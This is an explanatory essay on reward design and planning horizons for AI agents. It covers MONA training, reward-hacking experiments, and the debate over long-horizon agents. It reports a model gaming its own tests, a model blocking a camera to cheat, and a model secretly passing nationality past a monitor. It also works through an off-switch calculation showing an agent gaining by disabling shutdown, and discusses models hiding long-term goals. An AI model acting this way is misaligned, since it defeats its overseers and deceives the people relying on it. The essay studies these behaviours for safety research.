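ARC-AGI-3 tests exploration in current models. Its games come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the aim by acting. People can solve all of them. When the test came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%. In September the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that OpenAI's model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's record.

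These scores are hard to reconcile with the claim that language models can't explore, but they don't show that GPT-6 Astra would explore well in a bandit problem or on a task where mistakes have serious consequences. With the same rewards, the model's score on the same games rose from 62.7% to 99.9% when it had more help keeping track of what had happened. This fits an observation by Chen and colleagues that the software around a model often limits how long a task it can finish.

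METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's January 2026 table gave 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, although a later correction lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. By May, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours. It warned that its tasks are too short to measure horizons above 16 hours reliably, and it did not consider its June figures for GPT-5.6 Sol robust.

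A 50% success rate is a low standard for real work. If an agent is equally likely to go wrong in every minute of a task, a model that succeeds half the time on 16-hour tasks would succeed 90% of the time only on tasks of up to about 2.4 hours. Chen and colleagues caution that the trend may not carry over from benchmarks to messier tasks.

In tests like these, an agent can work for the equivalent of many hours without receiving a reward, so it doesn't need intermediate rewards to act. But its time horizon doesn't show whether it needed them to learn, because a developer could have got the same result with outcome rewards on tasks of increasing length, with step rewards, or with recordings of people at work. The experiments that compare reward schemes used much smaller models, and mostly tasks of 50 steps or fewer. They show that models can learn tasks of that length from outcome rewards, and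 that better credit assignment usually helps. However, a 16-hour task may involve thousands of steps, and far fewer of a model's early attempts at it would succeed.

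## Choosing rewards and horizons for an agent

A developer who trains an agent for a task of thousands of steps has to decide what to reward and how far ahead the agent should learn to look. Training can maximise the reward for the next step, for the next ten or for the whole attempt. The two decisions depend on each other, because a reward that works badly for an agent with a long horizon can be right for one with a short horizon.

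### Four combinations

A designer can reward the end or the means, and can give the agent a short or a long horizon. The three-state task of Marklund and colleagues shows what each combination produces. As before, each attempt to leave the common state has a 1% chance of success, and the agent must pass through the instrumental goal (reward −1) to reach the terminal goal (reward 100).

Suppose the designer rewards the means by giving the agent a reward equal to the value of each state it enters: 0 for the common state, 97.06 for the instrumental goal and 99.03 for the terminal goal. The table shows what the agent does and its average true reward per step.

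| The agent receives | It maximises the next state's reward | It maximises the long-run average |
|---|---|---|
| The true reward | Stays in the common state: 0 | Makes the round trip: 0.97 |
| The value of each state | Makes the round trip: 0.97 | Stays at the instrumental goal: −1 |

With the true reward and a short horizon, the agent never tries to leave the common state, because it sees only the possible loss of 1. With a long horizon, it takes the 100 into account. Rewarding the agent for the value of its state reverses the two results. The long-horizon agent stays at the instrumental goal because it can collect the reward there on every step. The short-horizon agent compares only the next states. Value rises by 97.1 from the common state to the instrumental goal and by 1.97 from there to the terminal goal, so the agent moves on each time.

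The horizon has to be very short for this to work. Suppose the agent at the instrumental goal maximises its total reward over the next two steps. Moving on at once gives 99.03 and then 0, while staying for one step and then moving on gives 97.06 + 99.03 = 196.09. The agent therefore stays, planning to leave at the next step. But it makes the same calculation at every step, so it never leaves. Using a discount factor above about 0.02 instead of a fixed cut-off has the same effect.

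The intermediate rewards also have to be accurate. If the designer overestimates the value of the instrumental goal by slightly more than 2%, it appears better than the terminal goal, and even the short-horizon agent stays at the instrumental goal.

The corridor and the boat race fit the same pattern. Potential-based shaping is the exception, because it makes rewarding means safe over a long horizon. An agent that has a short horizon and is rewarded for means follows its designer's judgement at each step, so it is only as far-sighted as the designer.

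### Training on approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned this last combination into a training method. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and the team works at Google DeepMind. At each step, training favours the action with the highest value of

immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's later prospects. The overseer may be a person, a hand-written rule or another model. Rewards from later steps never count towards an earlier action, so training adds no foresight beyond the overseer's. In the corridor with γ = 0.9, an overseer who knows that S1 is worth 11.87 gives the first step to the right an approval of 10.68. With the penalty of 1, that makes 9.68, compared with 1 for going left.

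MONA is meant to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designer would reject on understanding it. In a multi-step hack, at least two steps earn the high return only in combination. For example, an agent might disable a sensor and then do something the sensor would have reported. Designers usually correct the reward after noticing a hack, but this doesn't help with hacks they miss. MONA instead removes the incentive. Disabling the sensor brings no immediate reward, and the overseer has no reason to approve of it, so training doesn't favour it even if nobody recognises it as the start of a hack.

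Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three experiments. In two of them, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash performed two-step tasks. MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning used the same rewards for each step and differed only in whether the reward for the second step also counted towards the first.

In the coding task, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then a program to pass them. It earned reward for valid, correct tests, even if they covered the problem poorly, and then for the share of its own tests that its program passed. The team trained it on 649 problems and evaluated it on another 500. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, which bad programs could pass. It earned more measured reward than it did with MONA, but its programs did worse on tests it had not written. The result held across ten runs of each method, though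 the team had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training would have something to improve.

The loan task tested whether a model would learn to hide information. The model summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected the applicant using only the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The team constructed the data so that the applicant's finances predicted the "correct" decision 70% of the time and nationality always predicted it. The reward was 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4.

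The ordinarily trained model scored above that limit while almost never triggering the monitor. It had learned to describe the same finances more favourably for some nationalities than for others. A Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 got a favourable summary, but when the team changed "Welsh" to "English", the model's summary included a warning that she had very little money to spare. Changing the nationality on applications greatly reduced this model's score but hardly affected the score of the MONA model, which was close to the 0.4 limit.

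These results suggest that step rewards alone may not keep an agent honest. The ordinary model had a step reward for leaving out nationality, but its long horizon gave it an incentive to satisfy the monitor and still pass on the information. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that a designer who trains against a monitor should not use a full horizon unless hidden reasoning of this kind is tolerable.

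### Varying the horizon

The remaining experiment used a longer task on a 4 × 4 grid. The agent had up to 50 steps to push a box into a hole. It received a reward of 1 for doing so and −0.01 for every other step. A camera ended the attempt when it detected a box going in. The agent could earn a second reward by using one box to block the camera and then pushing both boxes into the hole. The team based approval on the value of each state under a policy that did the task as intended.

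With accurate approval and a horizon of one step, the agent pushed in a single box, but with a long horizon it learned to block the camera. When the team added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task reliably, but even with large errors, an intermediate horizon let it do well without cheating. In a version where the agent needed more boxes to block the camera, a longer horizon was safe. Finding a horizon that works therefore requires knowing how many steps a hack takes, which a designer can't know for a hack they haven't thought of.

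The team also trained neural networks on this task with PPO. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, calculated the final rates from the team's released data. The ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of attempts and did the task as intended in 7.7%. The MONA agent never cheated and did the task as intended in 99.9%. The original experiment had only three runs per method, and one of the ordinary runs never learned to cheat. In another test, MONA training started from a policy that always cheated and eliminated the cheating, so the method does more than steer exploration away from hacks.

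Looking further ahead doesn't always make an agent more capable. Farquhar and colleagues describe a three-step task in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91, because the option that looks better after two steps turns out badly on the third. The corridor agent that searched four steps and still took the 1 had a similar problem.

### Where approval comes from

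MONA's protection depends on the overseer judging an action before seeing its results. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's prediction in the loan task with an actual outcome. A fixed copy of the model read each summary and made the loan decision, and the decision's score determined the summary's approval. The model being trained soon learned again to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, because the fixed copy responded to that tone.

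This conflicts with much of the work on credit assignment. If a hack produces a high final score, methods such as GraphHCA also credit the steps that set up the hack. A designer can therefore use such methods safely only when the final score is hard to hack.

Predictions can have the same flaw. An overseer might ask, "Would this step help me to finish the task?" This is very safe, but it rules out any plan that the overseer couldn't carry out. Asking how useful the step will be if the agent continues allows more plans, and the main experiments used this kind of approval. An overseer could also consult a prediction market, where people bet on the result. Farquhar and colleagues point out that traders in the loan task might notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high score and so lead the overseer to approve the hack.

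Good approval is also hard to learn from examples. Heath trained two simple classifiers to predict whether an action in the camera task belonged to intended behaviour or to cheating, and used the difference between their predictions as approval. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9% of attempts. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work. An agent that usually fails has little opportunity to cheat, so this result is almost no evidence about whether learned approval is safe.

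### What a short horizon gives up

If approval equals the value of the next state under the best policy, a MONA agent acts optimally. If it equals the value under some expert's policy, Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent does at least as well as the expert. This is one round of policy iteration, which may not be enough to reach the best policy. For example, with the coin-tosser as the expert, the MONA agent in the corridor still takes the reward of 1.

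An agent trained with MONA generally won't learn plans whose merit the overseer can't see. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA would probably not discover such a move. Giving up such moves would have no benefit in Go, because the rules define winning exactly and a strange move that wins is a good move. When the score is imperfect, a strange plan with a high score may be brilliant or may exploit a flaw in the scoring, and the overseer may be unable to tell which.

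MONA also can't prevent a hack that takes only one step. In the coding task, the model could write a program that recognises each test input and returns the expected answer. The agent also still has an incentive to make its current action look better to the overseer than it is. A designer therefore has to divide the work into steps small enough that each can be judged and none can do unacceptable harm. In 2025 the team advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, whose mistakes developers could still catch and correct. Agents can now do much longer tasks, so this advice may soon be out of date.

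### The dispute over long-horizon agents

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the law should bar developers from building sufficiently capable agents with long planning horizons. Suppose an agent plans over long periods much better than people do and aims to maximise its reward. If people may at some point withhold that reward, the agent has a strong incentive to remove their control over it. The paper argues that long-term planners in general have the same incentive.

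A longer horizon can give an agent a reason to disable its off switch. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 per step, and before each step there is a 1% chance that its operators will switch it off for good. Disabling the switch would reduce its total reward by 5. Over the next 10 steps, the switch lowers its expected reward by only about 0.5, so an agent with that horizon leaves it alone. Over 100 steps, the switch lowers expected reward by about 37, so an agent with that horizon gains by disabling it.

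Cohen and colleagues think that testing is unlikely to reveal this tendency in a very capable agent. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, where Cohen is a research fellow, explains that testers may have to give an agent an opportunity to escape human control to find out whether it would. Without such tests, regulators need another way to decide which agents the ban covers. *Position* (2025) proposes regulating agents by the sequences of actions they take autonomously. Long-horizon agents already exist; OpenAI reported on a persistent model that works over long horizons in July 2026.

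Barak and Edelman argued in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022) that long-term planners would have less of an advantage than this suggests, because they would compete with people who have powerful short-term AI systems. A short-term system produces something that people can judge on its own merits, such as a program, a design or a proof. Barak and Edelman expect most of AI's usefulness to come from such systems.

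Their main reason is that the world is hard to predict. More intelligence improves forecasts up to a point, but beyond some horizon even the best forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb. They contrast an AI adviser, which explains how a decision will improve something measurable, with an AI chief executive, whose strategy people would have to follow blindly for years. Such a strategy can work in chess because the rules never change, but a company's plans depend on the choices of many unpredictable people.

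They also cite the scores of Swedish men in army entrance tests. Doctors averaged 7.4, chief executives of large companies 6.7 and mayors 6.2, which suggests that the jobs with the longest horizons don't go to the people with the highest scores. This evidence is weak, because the data cover only the range of human ability, and success in these jobs also depends on contacts and ambition. The argument from unpredictability is stronger, but it applies mainly to detailed plans. An agent can see without a detailed forecast that it will earn more if nobody switches it off, or that money and access to computers will probably be useful.

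If Barak and Edelman are right, MONA's limits matter less. An AI adviser resembles a MONA agent, since in both cases a person has to see why each step is a good idea. This requirement rules out plans that only an AI chief executive could find, but few of those plans may work in an unpredictable world.

### Goals that outlast their training

A short training horizon doesn't guarantee that an agent's goals will be short-term. In *Two sources of beyond-episode goals*, Carlsmith asks whether a model might come to care about what happens after the "episode", meaning the period over which training directly pressures it to care about consequences.

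One reason to expect this is that goals usually have no time limit. A model that learns to collect gold coins might learn to want coins during the episode or coins for ever, and both goals can lead to the same behaviour in training. A model may also measure time in words or clicks, so even a goal with a limit may extend over more calendar time than its designer intended. But training never directly rewards concern for later consequences, and penalises it whenever it interferes with the task. For example, a model with five minutes to solve a mathematics problem gets a low score if it spends them writing a letter urging future generations to solve it.

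Designers can strengthen this pressure by offering the model a choice between a few coins now and many coins after the episode, and penalising it for choosing the later coins. Carlsmith thinks this could work well on a model that doesn't understand that it is in training. A model that does understand might take the coins now to keep its long-term goal, and training would then reward it for hiding that goal.

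Carlsmith also considers whether training could create a long-term goal because a model with such a goal would try hard to score well. But extending a model's concern from one hour to two might not change its behaviour, so gradient descent may find no series of small improvements that leads to a long-term goal. He doesn't rule this out, since networks with very many weights often turn out to have paths of improvement that nobody expected.

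Memory can also lead an agent to act for the sake of distant effects, even if training rewards each action only for immediate approval. The agent may need a fact only after a hundred steps, so the designer trains its choice of what to remember on approval earned much later. Once the agent is in use, what it remembers also affects what it does. If it wrongly "remembers" that the user asked it to write something down, it will write it down, and having the note may repeatedly earn the later approval that its memory was trained on.

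No experiment here shows that this happens, but language-model agents do write notes and summaries for their own later use. A designer could have the overseer approve each note as if it were an action, but the overseer would then need to know what is worth remembering. Training the agent's note-writing on the final result would avoid that difficulty but bring back the long horizon.

### Questions for a designer

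**Can you score the final outcome?** If the score is reliable and the agent sometimes succeeds, the designer can reward only the final outcome and train over the whole attempt. If the agent can manipulate the score, longer horizons are more dangerous because the agent can prepare the deception many steps in advance. It helps to check what the agent can influence before scoring, such as the tests it wrote in the coding task.

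Rewarding an agent's steps by approval requires a judge who can tell a good step from a bad one before knowing how it turns out. An experienced engineer can often do this for a change to a program, so approval with a short horizon is practical there. Perhaps nobody can do it for a new approach to an unsolved problem. Approval would then be little more than noise, and the designer would do better to set easier problems or improve how the final result is scored.

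An agent that can return to a rewarded state may collect the same reward repeatedly. For example, if an agent that repairs software earns a point whenever a failing test passes, then with a long horizon it can break the program and repair it again for another point. Taking a point away whenever a passing test starts to fail removes the gain from this loop. Rewarding each test only once also removes it, provided the agent can't add tests of its own.

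**Can you undo the agent's mistakes?** An agent that works on a copy of a program can try bad ideas and learn from the results, since the designer can restore the copy. It can't learn this way from deleting a customer's only database or sending a confidential email. Irreversible actions like these need approval from a person or a separate check before the agent takes them, whatever reward and horizon the designer has chosen for the rest of the task.
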